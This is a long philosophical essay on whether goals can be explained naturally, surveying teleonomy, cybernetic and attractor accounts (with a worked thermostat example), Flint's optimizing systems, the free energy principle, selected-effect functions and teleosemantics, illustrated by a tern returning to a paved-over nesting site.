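# Can goals be explained in natural terms? Teleosemantics, attractors and constraints

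## What it would take to explain a goal in natural terms

People describe animals, organs and machines as having goals. A falcon dives to catch prey, the kidneys work to keep the blood's water content steady, and a thermostat tries to hold a room at 20 degrees. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about what such descriptions mean, and much of the modern debate is about whether anyone can explain them without assuming a mind that intends the outcome.

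Many birds return to the same nest site year after year, a habit ecologists call site fidelity (University of Washington, 2022, summarizing the research). But the sites do not always last. *Movement patterns of foraging common terns (Sterna hirundo)* mapped the feeding places of terns that bred on South Island, in coastal Virginia, and that colony has since lost its site. Suppose a tern spends the winter in the south while builders pave over its nesting ground. In spring it flies north, corrects for crosswinds, passes several usable beaches and arrives over asphalt. The old breeding ground seems to have been the goal of the flight, but the tern could not reach it because it no longer existed. The tern reached the asphalt instead, which nobody would call its goal.

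A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, whether or not it comes about. A function is what a part or trait is for, as pumping blood is what the heart is for. Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. To naturalise a notion is to explain it using only facts that do not already involve it, such as facts about causes, natural selection or the dynamics of a system. Naturalising goals would mean explaining what makes the breeding ground the tern's goal without using "goal", "purpose" or "intention".

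In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something, which thoughts, wishes and sentences have. The content of a representation is what it represents as being so or, for a desire, what it is a desire to bring about. In *Intentional Inexistence*, Chisholm takes from the philosopher Franz Brentano the idea that desires, hopes and searches can have objects that do not exist. For example, Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were no honest men. Brentano added that nothing merely physical shows anything like this. The tern's flight looks like a counterexample, unless a mind in the bird gives the flight its direction, or the flight has no direction and people only talk as if it did.

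### Why the outcome cannot be the cause

Teleological explanations appear to run backwards in time. According to Garson's *Function and Teleology*, they explain a thing's existence, form or location by referring to a future state that the thing tends to bring about. But later events do not cause earlier ones. The tern sets out weeks before it arrives, so its arrival cannot have caused the flight.

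Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks that this old complaint rests on a misunderstanding. A teleological explanation does not imply that the future event ever happens. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to influence it. This seems correct, but something must still make it true that the knife is for cutting. If the cutting never happens, the candidates are the knife as it now is, its history, and the people who describe it.

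The same goes for the tern. Its breeding ground existed last year, so a memory or some other trace of the place could steer the flight by ordinary causation. But that doesn't explain why the place counts as the goal when the flight has so many other causes. Lengthening days may have triggered the flight, and the fish the tern ate last year helped build its wings, but neither is the goal of the flight.

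### Goals and functions

Treating a behaviour's goal as its function would make goals easier to explain, and often does no harm, but the two concepts differ. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that when a bird dances to attract mates, it makes almost no difference whether we call attracting mates the function of the dance or its goal. But any trait can have a function, including a stag's antlers, and it makes no sense to ask what the antlers' goal is, because goals belong to behaviours, processes and whole organisms.

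Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The standard example comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them at a roughly constant intensity. An experimenter can establish this with artificial lamps. The function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

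Okasha agrees that light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but says the habit is unlikely to have evolved because of oxygen. The leading hypothesis is that it helps them avoid predators. The distinction still holds after this correction, because in a tank with a lamp and no fish, the plankton would presumably keep following the light even with nothing to hide from.

Okasha is less convinced by another of Wright's suggestions, that a function can be a later consequence of the goal. If achieving the goal leads to something else that improves the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, then achieving the goal improves those chances too. Either could be the function, and choosing between them is partly a matter of convention. The goal and the function are clearly separate only when the benefit accompanies the goal without being caused by it, as safety accompanies dim water.

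For the tern, *g* is returning to its old nesting ground and *c* is raising chicks there. On Okasha's argument, both are candidates for the function. But after the ground has been built on, the tern still flies back, even though it can no longer raise chicks there. *Site fidelity as a maladaptive behavior in the Anthropocene* reviews evidence that returning to a familiar place can become harmful to real animals when their surroundings change faster than their species evolves. So we can't infer an animal's goal from what would currently benefit it.

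### Mayr's programme and Nagel's objections

Biologists wanted a respectable way to talk about goals long before philosophers agreed on one. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that for a while his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but avoided saying that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could say a system was directed toward an end without implying that future events cause present ones.

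Pittendrigh never defined "end-directed", and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr tried to supply a definition. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), Mayr calls a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A programme is coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. It is material and exists before the process begins. Because it already encodes the goal, the goal does not lie in the future, and Mayr can avoid backward causation. Hot iron cools and rivers reach the sea through natural laws alone, without a programme. Mayr calls such processes teleomatic and holds that they have end points but no goals.

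Some programmes are closed, with all the instructions in the DNA. Others are open, and experience fills in part of them. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns which object to follow. A tern's programme would also be open if the bird inherited a tendency to return to its breeding ground but learned where that was. Paving the breeding ground would not change the programme in the bird, so Mayr can account for a goal that no longer exists.

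The philosopher Ernest Nagel was not persuaded. In his 1977 lectures, which *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) discusses at length, he divided accounts of goal-directedness into three kinds. One is the intentional view, which is modelled on human action, where a person's intention to reach a goal exists before the action and causes it. This view also avoids backward causation, but it fits badly with plants, kidneys and machines. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend it to any process that starts from an inner state resembling a desire, but Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog.

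Nagel raised several objections to Mayr's programme view. One is that people judge which processes have goals without inspecting a programme. Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha disagrees, and seems to be right, because how people recognise a thing is a separate question from what it is. People could recognise water, for example, long before anyone knew its composition.

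Nagel's example of the knee-jerk is a stronger objection. A programme controls the reflex, yet the reflex does not seem to have a goal. Mayr answered that some reflexes plainly do have one, such as the blink that protects the eye, and that the knee-jerk may be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the heart's work. That is plausible, but if the blink has a goal and the knee-jerk has none because only the blink was useful to the animal's ancestors, then having a goal depends on natural selection, whereas the definition made it depend on the programme.

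Nagel also doubted that Mayr could distinguish programmes from ordinary physical laws, and raised radioactive decay as a problem case. Mayr replied that every lump of uranium decays under the same laws, whereas programmes are highly specific and often unique, and that a process can be predictable without being programmed.

Okasha regards the genetic programme as at best a metaphor because of how genes respond to their surroundings. Mayr's definition of a programme also includes the phrase "toward a goal", so it uses the notion it should explain. Garson suggests reading "coded information" as a kind of representation that needs no mind. But most attempts to naturalise representation in biology rely on the notion of function, so anyone who takes this route must avoid also explaining functions by representations.

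Nagel preferred the system-property view, on which having a goal depends on how the parts of a system work together. For example, the body keeps the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. Muscles release more water into the blood when the level falls, and kidneys extract more when it rises. On this view, a goal-directed system needs plasticity, which is the ability to reach an outcome by different routes, and persistence, which is the ability to compensate for disturbances on the way. The system doesn't need a mind or an evolutionary history.

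### Four tests

Okasha thinks no version of the system-property view has worked, and gives three reasons. Each is a fair test for any account of goals. A fourth test follows from the aim of naturalising goals.

1. The account must exclude marbles in bowls. A marble that someone releases at the rim rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and few people want to call the bottom its goal.
2. It must allow failure. A system can have a goal that it never reaches, or that nothing could reach any more, like the tern's breeding ground or the natal stream of a salmon after the stream has dried up.
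3. It must say which goal it is. When a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, its posture alone does not settle whether it is waiting for a mouse or for a bird. The example is the philosopher Israel Scheffler's, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses it to show how little the observed behaviour settles.
4. It must not assume a mind. Tugby points out that anyone who grounds a missile's goal in its designer's intentions has explained one teleological notion by another.

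These tests are hard to pass together. The easy way to allow for failure is to put a representation of the goal inside the system, which also settles which goal the system has. Garson reports that some defenders of feedback theories did this, and then had to explain representation without covertly assuming a mind or a function. An account that stays with observable behaviour avoids this problem, but it explains little about a bird circling over asphalt.

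The tests are not entirely neutral either. Tugby is open to the water cycle having a goal, and McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, reject the assumption that living things have goals and non-living things have none. Both views could still deny that the marble has a goal, but they would classify other cases in an unusual way. Okasha raises the deeper doubt that the growth of an embryo, the foraging of an animal and the running of an engine, which work by quite different mechanisms, may belong together only because they all remind people of someone pursuing an aim. If so, the tests would measure how people tend to describe things, and there might be no single property for an account to capture.

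### Four positions

On the attractor view, which developed from Nagel's, a goal is an outcome that a system tends towards from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance.

On the selected-effect view, a goal is an effect that explains why natural selection kept a behaviour or the mechanism behind it. Teleosemantics extends this idea to the content of mental states, using biological norms to explain how a belief or desire can go wrong.

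In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama defend a version of the constraint view. This view locates goals in the constraints by which a living system maintains itself, regardless of what its ancestors did.

On the attribution view, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous, the breeding ground is the tern's goal if we can predict what the bird does well by treating it as an agent that wants to get there. On this view, there is no further question about whether the bird really wants anything.

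## Goals as stable outcomes a system returns to

The attractor view grew out of engineering work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one.

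In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth tried to classify an object's behaviour without looking inside the object. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, but used examples to show that the distinction is still useful. They counted a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as purposeful, but not a clock, because although its designer had a purpose, its movement isn't directed to any final condition.

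The torpedo works by negative feedback. At each moment the error, the difference between the torpedo's present state and the final state, controls its next movement, which reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour that works this way "teleological". The error exists in the present, so the future hit does not have to influence the torpedo, and teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism.

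Some purposeful behaviour involves no correction during the movement. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues class this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Presumably the feedback here is the snake's view of the frog before it strikes. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts where the mouse will be and runs towards that place.

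Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. Suppose a machine steering towards a moving light turns too far. It then turns back too hard and overshoots the other way, and its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. So the cybernetic account allowed for some failures from the start, although a tern whose breeding ground has been paved over gets no signals from it to correct its course by.

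### Plasticity and persistence

Negative feedback is a mechanism, and other mechanisms might produce the same pattern of behaviour. Several later theorists tried to describe the pattern itself. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite concentrated on the range of circumstances in which a behaviour ends in the same outcome. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, asked what the system would have done if the circumstances had been different. Nagel called a system with the right pattern "directively organized". Tugby condenses this tradition into exact definitions of plasticity and persistence:

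- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it responds to any disturbance within a certain range, internal or external, with compensatory changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.

A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. None of these definitions mentions a goal or a purpose. On the system-property view, having both properties is also enough to make a system goal-directed.

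A falcon hunting over a field passes both tests. It can reach its prey from any part of the field, and it changes its flight if the prey runs or an obstacle gets in the way. The human body also passes, with a temperature of 37 degrees as the outcome. It holds that temperature in warm and cold places, and compensates when the air suddenly cools.

Both properties come in degrees. The falcon compensates when a vole swerves but not when its own wing breaks, so it is persistent only over a certain range of disturbances. Two systems with the same goal could therefore differ greatly in how strongly they are directed at it.

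The definitions also do not require a designer, so a working thermostat formed by accident from a heap of parts would be as goal-directed as one from a factory. A designer's intention does not guarantee that a system has the intended goal either. Tugby cites a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener noted that a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. That seems right, because an engineer who wanted to know what the weapon would hit would examine how it steers and treat the designer's intentions as at best a clue.

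### Attractors, basins and a heated room

The mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how things change over time, makes these ideas more precise. A state is a description of everything about a system at one moment that matters for what happens next. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and the system traces a path through this space as it changes. An attractor is a state or set of states that the system tends towards from many starting points, and its basin of attraction is the set of all such starting points.

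A room with a thermostat is about the simplest example. Suppose the thermostat controls heating and cooling so that the temperature *T*, in degrees, changes at this hourly rate:

dT/dt = −0.5(T − 20)

The term in brackets is the error, which is how far the room is from 20 degrees. The minus sign makes the feedback negative, so the room warms when it is below 20 degrees and cools when it is above. The number 0.5 sets the strength of the response. At 14 degrees the error is −6 and the room warms at three degrees an hour, but at 19 degrees it warms at only half a degree an hour.

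If the room starts at temperature T₀, its temperature after *t* hours is 20 + (T₀ − 20)e^(−0.5t). A room that starts at 14 degrees reaches about 17.8 after two hours and 19.7 after six. The last column of the table gives the temperatures when someone opens a window at the start and the draught removes one degree an hour.

| Hours | Start at 14, window closed | Start at 26, window closed | Start at 14, window open |
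|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 17.8 |

The state space here is a line of possible temperatures. With the window closed, the attractor is a single point, 20 degrees, and the basin is the whole line. A real heater has a maximum output, so a real room would have a smaller basin. The room is plastic with respect to 20 degrees because it approaches that temperature from both sides.

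The thermostat is only partly persistent. With the window open, the equation becomes dT/dt = −0.5(T − 20) − 1, which is the same as −0.5(T − 18), so the room settles at 18 degrees instead of 20. The thermostat compensates for some of the heat loss, since otherwise the room would keep losing a degree every hour, but the attractor still moves. This makes it awkward to equate the goal with the resting point, because opening a window does not seem to change the temperature the thermostat is aiming for.

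One reply is that the goal is a range of temperatures. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between roughly 35 and 40 degrees. If anything from 18 to 22 will do, the room with the open window still reaches its goal. Another reply is that a better controller would not have the problem. Engineers often add a term that keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold, which returns the room to 20 even with the window open. For the simple thermostat, however, a defender of the attractor view who wants the goal to be exactly 20 degrees has to say that the goal is the attractor of the undisturbed system. The defender then has to decide what counts as a disturbance and what counts as part of the system.

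Attractors can be much more complicated than a point on a line. Cool, Hartl and colleagues studied them in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), using Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid has a value between 0 and 1 and one rule updates every cell based on the cells around it. Some patterns keep their shape as they glide across the grid. The researchers treated each such pattern as an attractor and probed its basin by blocking out small squares, so that the surrounding cells received no information from them. They counted a pattern as recovered if its shape returned to the range of variation they had measured in undisturbed runs.

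Depending on where the square was, a pattern might recover quickly, recover slowly, turn into something else or die. When it recovered, its shape returned but its direction of travel often did not. The attractor is therefore a large set of states that includes the same shape at every position and heading. Three of the four patterns also tended to turn away from larger blocked regions, although nobody had designed or selected them to do so. Cool and colleagues suggest that the patterns' more basic goal is to keep their shape and that the turning is a by-product of how they recover it, though an observer might well conclude that their goal was to avoid the unknown. The largest turns occurred only with long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted, which suggests that those patterns had come close to the edge of the basin.

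### Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium attractors

The heated-room equation also describes a cold drink warming up on a table in a 20-degree room, but few people would say that the drink has a goal. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen therefore identifies goals with a narrower class of attractors, those that are far from equilibrium. A system is at equilibrium when it has settled into a state that needs no supply of energy to continue, as the drink has once it reaches room temperature. A room at 20 degrees in winter is far from equilibrium because it would cool towards the temperature outside if the heater stopped. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed system must intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

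Earlier writers had treated several features as signs of goal-directedness, and Heylighen argues that the attractor explains all of them. The reasoning is fairly simple:

1. Equifinality means that different starting states lead to the same final state. This is true of any two states in the same basin.
2. Plasticity follows because each starting state has its own path to the attractor, so there are many routes to one outcome.
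3. Persistence follows because a disturbance just moves the system to another state. If the new state is still in the basin, the system heads for the attractor from there.
4. Negative feedback is what this looks like near the attractor, where a deviation leads to changes that eventually cancel it.
5. Concerted action is the way in which many parts seem to work together towards one result. The state of a system includes the states of all its parts, so when the system moves towards the attractor, the parts change together. In a cold person, for example, the muscles shiver while the blood vessels near the skin narrow.

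This derivation is the best argument for the attractor view because it gives a common explanation for signs that would otherwise be a list of things people happen to notice about falcons and missiles. It also predicts where the signs will stop, because compensation should fail once a disturbance pushes the system out of the basin.

Moving targets are not a serious problem for this view. A missile chasing an aircraft never returns to a fixed place, but if the state includes the distance between the two, the goal is a distance of zero. A system can then change constantly while keeping the same goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which draws on Heylighen's account, notes that a system needs no inner process of anticipation to compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor that keeps it alive. This makes the view easy to apply to bacteria and plants.

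*The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group CLEA in Brussels, argues that a system far from equilibrium must also succeed despite disturbances to be effectively goal-directed, and that it should handle as wide a range of disturbances as possible. The group considers convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, too fragile to qualify. They need a constant supply of energy, but a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy them.

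The group also has a hypothesis about the origin of the first goals. It models networks of chemical reactions that are closed, meaning they make no substances outside the original set, and self-producing, meaning they replace whatever they use up. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) defines perturbations, actions and goals for such networks. In the group's simulations, networks with larger basins withstood more disturbance. CLEA proposes that repeated disturbances would knock networks out of small basins until they landed in large ones and stayed there. If so, some chemical systems had survival as a goal before natural selection began to refine how they achieved it. The group does not yet know under what conditions large basins form, or how large they would need to be.

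Cool and colleagues object to restricting goals to far-from-equilibrium systems. Lenia has no quantity that clearly corresponds to energy, so its patterns would not qualify however well they recovered. They would prefer a continuous scale that depends on the shape of the basin and the structure of the attractor, with a ball in a bowl at the low end. They have not worked out such a scale, and they leave open whether basin geometry could provide one.

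### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint came to a similar view from computer science. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint compares a program that solves a mathematical problem with a team of people building a house. In both cases, Flint argues, something moves predictably towards a small set of outcomes and recovers if someone interferes. If a visitor knocked down some of the walls at night, the builders would rebuild them the next day.

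Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target configuration set from any configuration in a basin of attraction, and that continues to do so, with the same target set, despite perturbations (changes made to the system during the process). The target set has to be small compared with the basin. This rules out a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does nothing to bring back water that is outside. The definition also rules out balls bouncing around a billiard table, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest.

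Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and calculates (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is correct. It then changes the guess slightly in the direction that makes this quantity smaller, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down, and the program still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash if someone overwrote an important number halfway through.

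The basin is much smaller than the one Flint describes, which contains every number the computer can store. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program goes to −1.414, the other square root of two. If the new guess is 100, the program overcorrects badly. The next guess is about −3,900, the one after that is in the hundreds of millions, and within a few more steps the numbers become too big for the program to handle. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same overshooting in the machine that chases a light. Flint's definition still holds, since it requires only a basin larger than the target set, but the example shows how easily a designer can misjudge the limits of a goal-directed system.

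Robustness is one of several measures Flint proposes for optimizing systems. It is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be, without changing where the system tends to end up. A ball in a valley is slightly robust, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier in its way stops it. A robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and the robot together form a more robust system. Flint considers the difference between the two systems one of degree.

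An optimizing system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Altering a few memory cells in a robot that pushes a ball to the lowest point of a valley might make it push the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, there is generally no tiny change to the ball and valley that would do that. A tree is in between, because its leaves would grow in a different shape only if someone changed the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is easy to retarget, since a small turn of the dial moves the attractor from 20 degrees to 22 and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

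When people talk about a system's goal, they often have in mind something they could change separately from the system's abilities, as a driver can enter a new destination in a car's navigation. Retargetability captures this idea, while basin size does not. But Flint does not require an optimizing system to be retargetable, or claim that every optimizing system is a goal-directed agent. Flint classifies a growing tree, for example, as an optimizing system but not an agent. The definition also applies to a whole system, including whatever it acts on. The attractor in the heated room belongs to the thermostat, the heater and the air together, so anyone who says that the *thermostat* has the goal needs a further reason for picking out that part.

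### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle restates the idea in terms of probability. A living body spends its time in a small part of its state space, so a good model of the body gives those states a high probability. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a body temperature of 37 degrees has low surprisal and one of 30 has high surprisal. Variational free energy is never smaller than surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. It can do so by revising its model or by acting until its observations fit the model, as a cold animal shivers until it is warm again. In these terms, returning to an attractor means returning to unsurprising states. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025) adds that more precise beliefs produce deeper attractors, which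 make the system harder to dislodge. In *Carving teleology at its joints* (2024), Beni and Friston regard the principle as an heir to the cybernetic tradition, but they distinguish systems that also model the consequences of their possible actions from those that only minimise free energy from moment to moment. For a system that models these consequences, a goal is an intended future state that may not come about, so on this view people can have goals, unlike the weather.

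### Why functions might depend on goals

If attractors explain goals, they may also explain functions. Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse held that a part has a function because it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to, and Tugby defends a version of this goal-contribution theory. The function of shivering, for example, is to help keep the body at 37 degrees. The theory also explains how a stag's antlers can have a function without having a goal of their own, since they can contribute to the stag's goals.

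Anyone who explains functions by goals cannot then explain goals by functions, so the order matters. One reason to start with goals is that a physiologist can establish that the body holds its temperature near 37 degrees before knowing what any part of the process is for. It is much harder to say what shivering is for without mentioning the temperature it helps to maintain. Another reason, from Nagel's programme, is that if plasticity and persistence are enough to explain goals, and functions are contributions to goals, then ordinary causes are enough to explain both.

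New traits provide another argument. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, imagine a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new type of sugar. This ability helps the bacterium survive straight away, before natural selection has had time to favour it. If functions come from past selection, the ability has no function yet, which seems wrong to them. The goal-contribution theory allows it to have one immediately. The theory also separates functions from side effects. Neurons produce electrical signals and heat, but only the signals contribute to the organism's goals in the relevant way.

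Dong and Piccinini modify the older theory. They think that Boorse's version, which defines goals through goal-directed systems, has trouble with malfunction, and that being part of a goal-directed system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a function. They instead define a function as a regular contribution to one of four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, headaches do not gain the function of protecting people from bombs, because they don't do so regularly. A trait malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. A heart that pumps too little blood is malfunctioning, but digestion that slows down during hard exercise is not, because the muscles need the blood more.

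This improves the theory of function but weakens its connection with attractors. Survival fits the attractor view well, because a living body keeps returning to the states in which it can stay alive, but reproduction fits badly. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, permanently leaving the basin that its body spent its life returning to. One could say that the salmon population has the attractor, since Dong and Piccinini describe their four goals as ones that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. But each fish does its own swimming, and it would be odd if the goal of that swimming belonged only to the population.

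## Purposes as selected effects, and the teleosemantic account of content

The selected-effect view easily accounts for Pacific salmon, which fit the attractor view badly. Salmon swim upstream today because earlier salmon that swam upstream to spawn left offspring that inherited the tendency.

Wright, who used plankton to separate goals from functions, gave this view its classic formula in 1973. The function of X is Z if and only if:

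1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart is there because it circulates blood, and the circulation is a result of the heart being there. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but that sound is not why we have hearts, so it fails the first condition.

The word "because" makes the two conditions too broad. Boorse pointed out in 1976 that obesity may keep a man from exercising, and that the lack of exercise may keep him obese. His obesity is then there because it prevents exercise, and the lack of exercise is a consequence of his obesity, so both conditions hold. But preventing exercise is surely not what obesity is for.

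The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by tying the "because" to selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Neander's definition for physiology. A part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Millikan calls functions of this general kind proper functions. The obese man's weight has no such function, because a loop within one man's life is not a history in which some variants outdid others. The heart's red colour has none either. It passes from parent to offspring along with the pumping, but it did not help to cause the selection. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that selection can single out one of two effects that always go together, a dispute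 that comes up later.)

Zebra stripes illustrate how a trait's effects can explain why the trait exists without any influence from the future. According to *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024), the leading hypothesis is that stripes deter biting flies, since tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. If this is right, zebras have stripes now because stripes deterred flies in the past, and striped zebras therefore left more offspring than plain ones. The flies that a zebra's stripes deter today don't help explain why it has stripes.

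The relevant selection also has to be fairly recent. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection shaped for flying, but flippers are not for flying. Many defenders of the view therefore count only the selection that has recently maintained a trait.

### How a part can fail at its function

The pineal gland, in the brain, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. If an injury leaves someone's gland unable to secrete any, it still has that function but fails to perform it. Garson explains that whether a trait has a function depends entirely on its history, and its ability to perform that function depends entirely on its present condition.

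Malfunction is harder to explain on accounts that ignore history. On the philosopher Robert Cummins's account, for example, a part's function is what it contributes to some activity of the larger system. The injured gland contributes nothing, so it is not clear what it is failing to do. Some of Cummins's allies reply that biology does not need the concept of malfunction, and others that a malfunctioning part is just a statistically unusual one. The second reply oddly implies that if a disease damaged nearly everyone's pineal gland, the damaged glands would be normal.

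Philosophers often call functions "normative" because parts can fail to perform them, but on the selected-effect view this does not mean that anyone ought to help them do so. For example, the coat of a virus has the function of getting the virus into cells. Saying that the coat is "supposed to" do this means only that earlier coats did it and that the virus still exists as a result.

### Garson's extension to learning

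Much of what animals do is learned, and learning happens too fast for natural selection to shape each result. Garson therefore proposes a generalised theory in which a trait can gain a function in two ways. What the trait does may have led to its differential reproduction, meaning that it left more copies than other variants in the same population, or to its differential retention, which only requires that it outlasted them.

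For example, an infant may discover by trial and error that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so keep the piercing cry and drop the softer one. On the generalised theory, the piercing cry then has the function of attracting the father, although evolution may never have favoured that cry. Likewise, a group of neurons that outlasts its neighbours because of something it does has the function of doing it.

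Learned functions can conflict with inherited ones. The brain's reward system has the evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex, but in a drug user it may acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead. One critic regards such conflicts as a defect of the theory. Garson welcomes them, and argues that a theory of belief is not defective because it allows people to hold contradictory beliefs. Allowing such conflicts is an advantage in an account of goals, because an addict does seem to pursue something that evolution did not favour.

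A more serious worry is that the theory attributes functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, yet resisting erosion is not the purpose of their hardness. Garson first replied that selection happens only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock on a beach does not affect how fast another erodes. Neander then gave the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson added the requirement that each member interact with many others, and the philosopher Peter Schulte responded with the example of a rockfall, in which rocks collide repeatedly on the way down a mountain. Garson now accepts that Schulte's criticism calls for a substantive revision of the theory.

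Limiting the selected-effects account to things that reproduce would not remove the problem. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. The smooth ones come to outnumber the rough ones, but their smoothness still does not seem to be for anything.

Another way to cover learning is to keep the older theory and use Millikan's idea of a derived function. A chameleon's camouflage system has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it. When the animal sits on a brown branch, its brown colour has the derived function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that exact shade. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's theory can already give functions to the products of learning in this way.

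Derived functions also apply to the tern. Natural selection may have favoured a mechanism that returns each tern to wherever it bred before, though it cannot have favoured flying to one particular stretch of Virginia coast in all terns, since most of them breed elsewhere. Once a tern has learned its site, the state that steers its flight has the derived function of getting it there. The state keeps this function even if builders pave over the site, just as a pineal gland keeps its function after an injury.

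### From function to content

The tern's steering state now has a function, but it may not yet be *about* anything. It is hard to explain what a thought or signal is about just by what causes it, because the wrong things can cause it too. David Papineau's example in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993) is a plastic ice-cream, which can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you. If content were whatever causes a belief, this one would mean "a real ice-cream or a plastic one", and nobody could ever be wrong.

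Desires raise the same problem in reverse. Suppose someone buys an ice-cream because they want something sweet, and gets sticky fingers. If a desire were for whatever it brings about, this one would be for sticky fingers as well as sweetness. An account of goals has to separate the outcomes a system aims at from the others it produces.

Teleosemantics does this with functions. In Millikan's version, every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning has fitted producer and consumer to each other. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, sets out how content follows:

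1. A consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end E.
3. There is a condition C that ensures that B leads to E.
4. The producer has the function of making R when C obtains, and C is what R represents.

| Representation | Consumer | Behaviour (B) | End (E) | Content (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beaver's tail-splash | Nearby beavers | Diving for cover | Escaping harm | Danger here now |
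| A honeybee's dance | Other bees in the hive | Flying a certain way for a certain distance | Finding nectar | Nectar at that place |
| A thirsty monkey's belief about a stream | The monkey's thirst | Walking to the stream | Getting water | Water in the stream |

In the last row, the producer and the consumer are both inside one animal. The bee's dance shows how a signal can have content that no earlier signal had. The dance's direction and length vary with the position of the nectar, so a dance for a new position gets its content from the general rule that links dances to places.

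None of these steps requires the consumer to understand the signal. A beaver "interprets" the splash by diving, which avoids the regress that would arise if each representation needed a further thought to interpret it.

### The monkeys' alarm call

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so on Papineau's account the eagle call means that there is an eagle.

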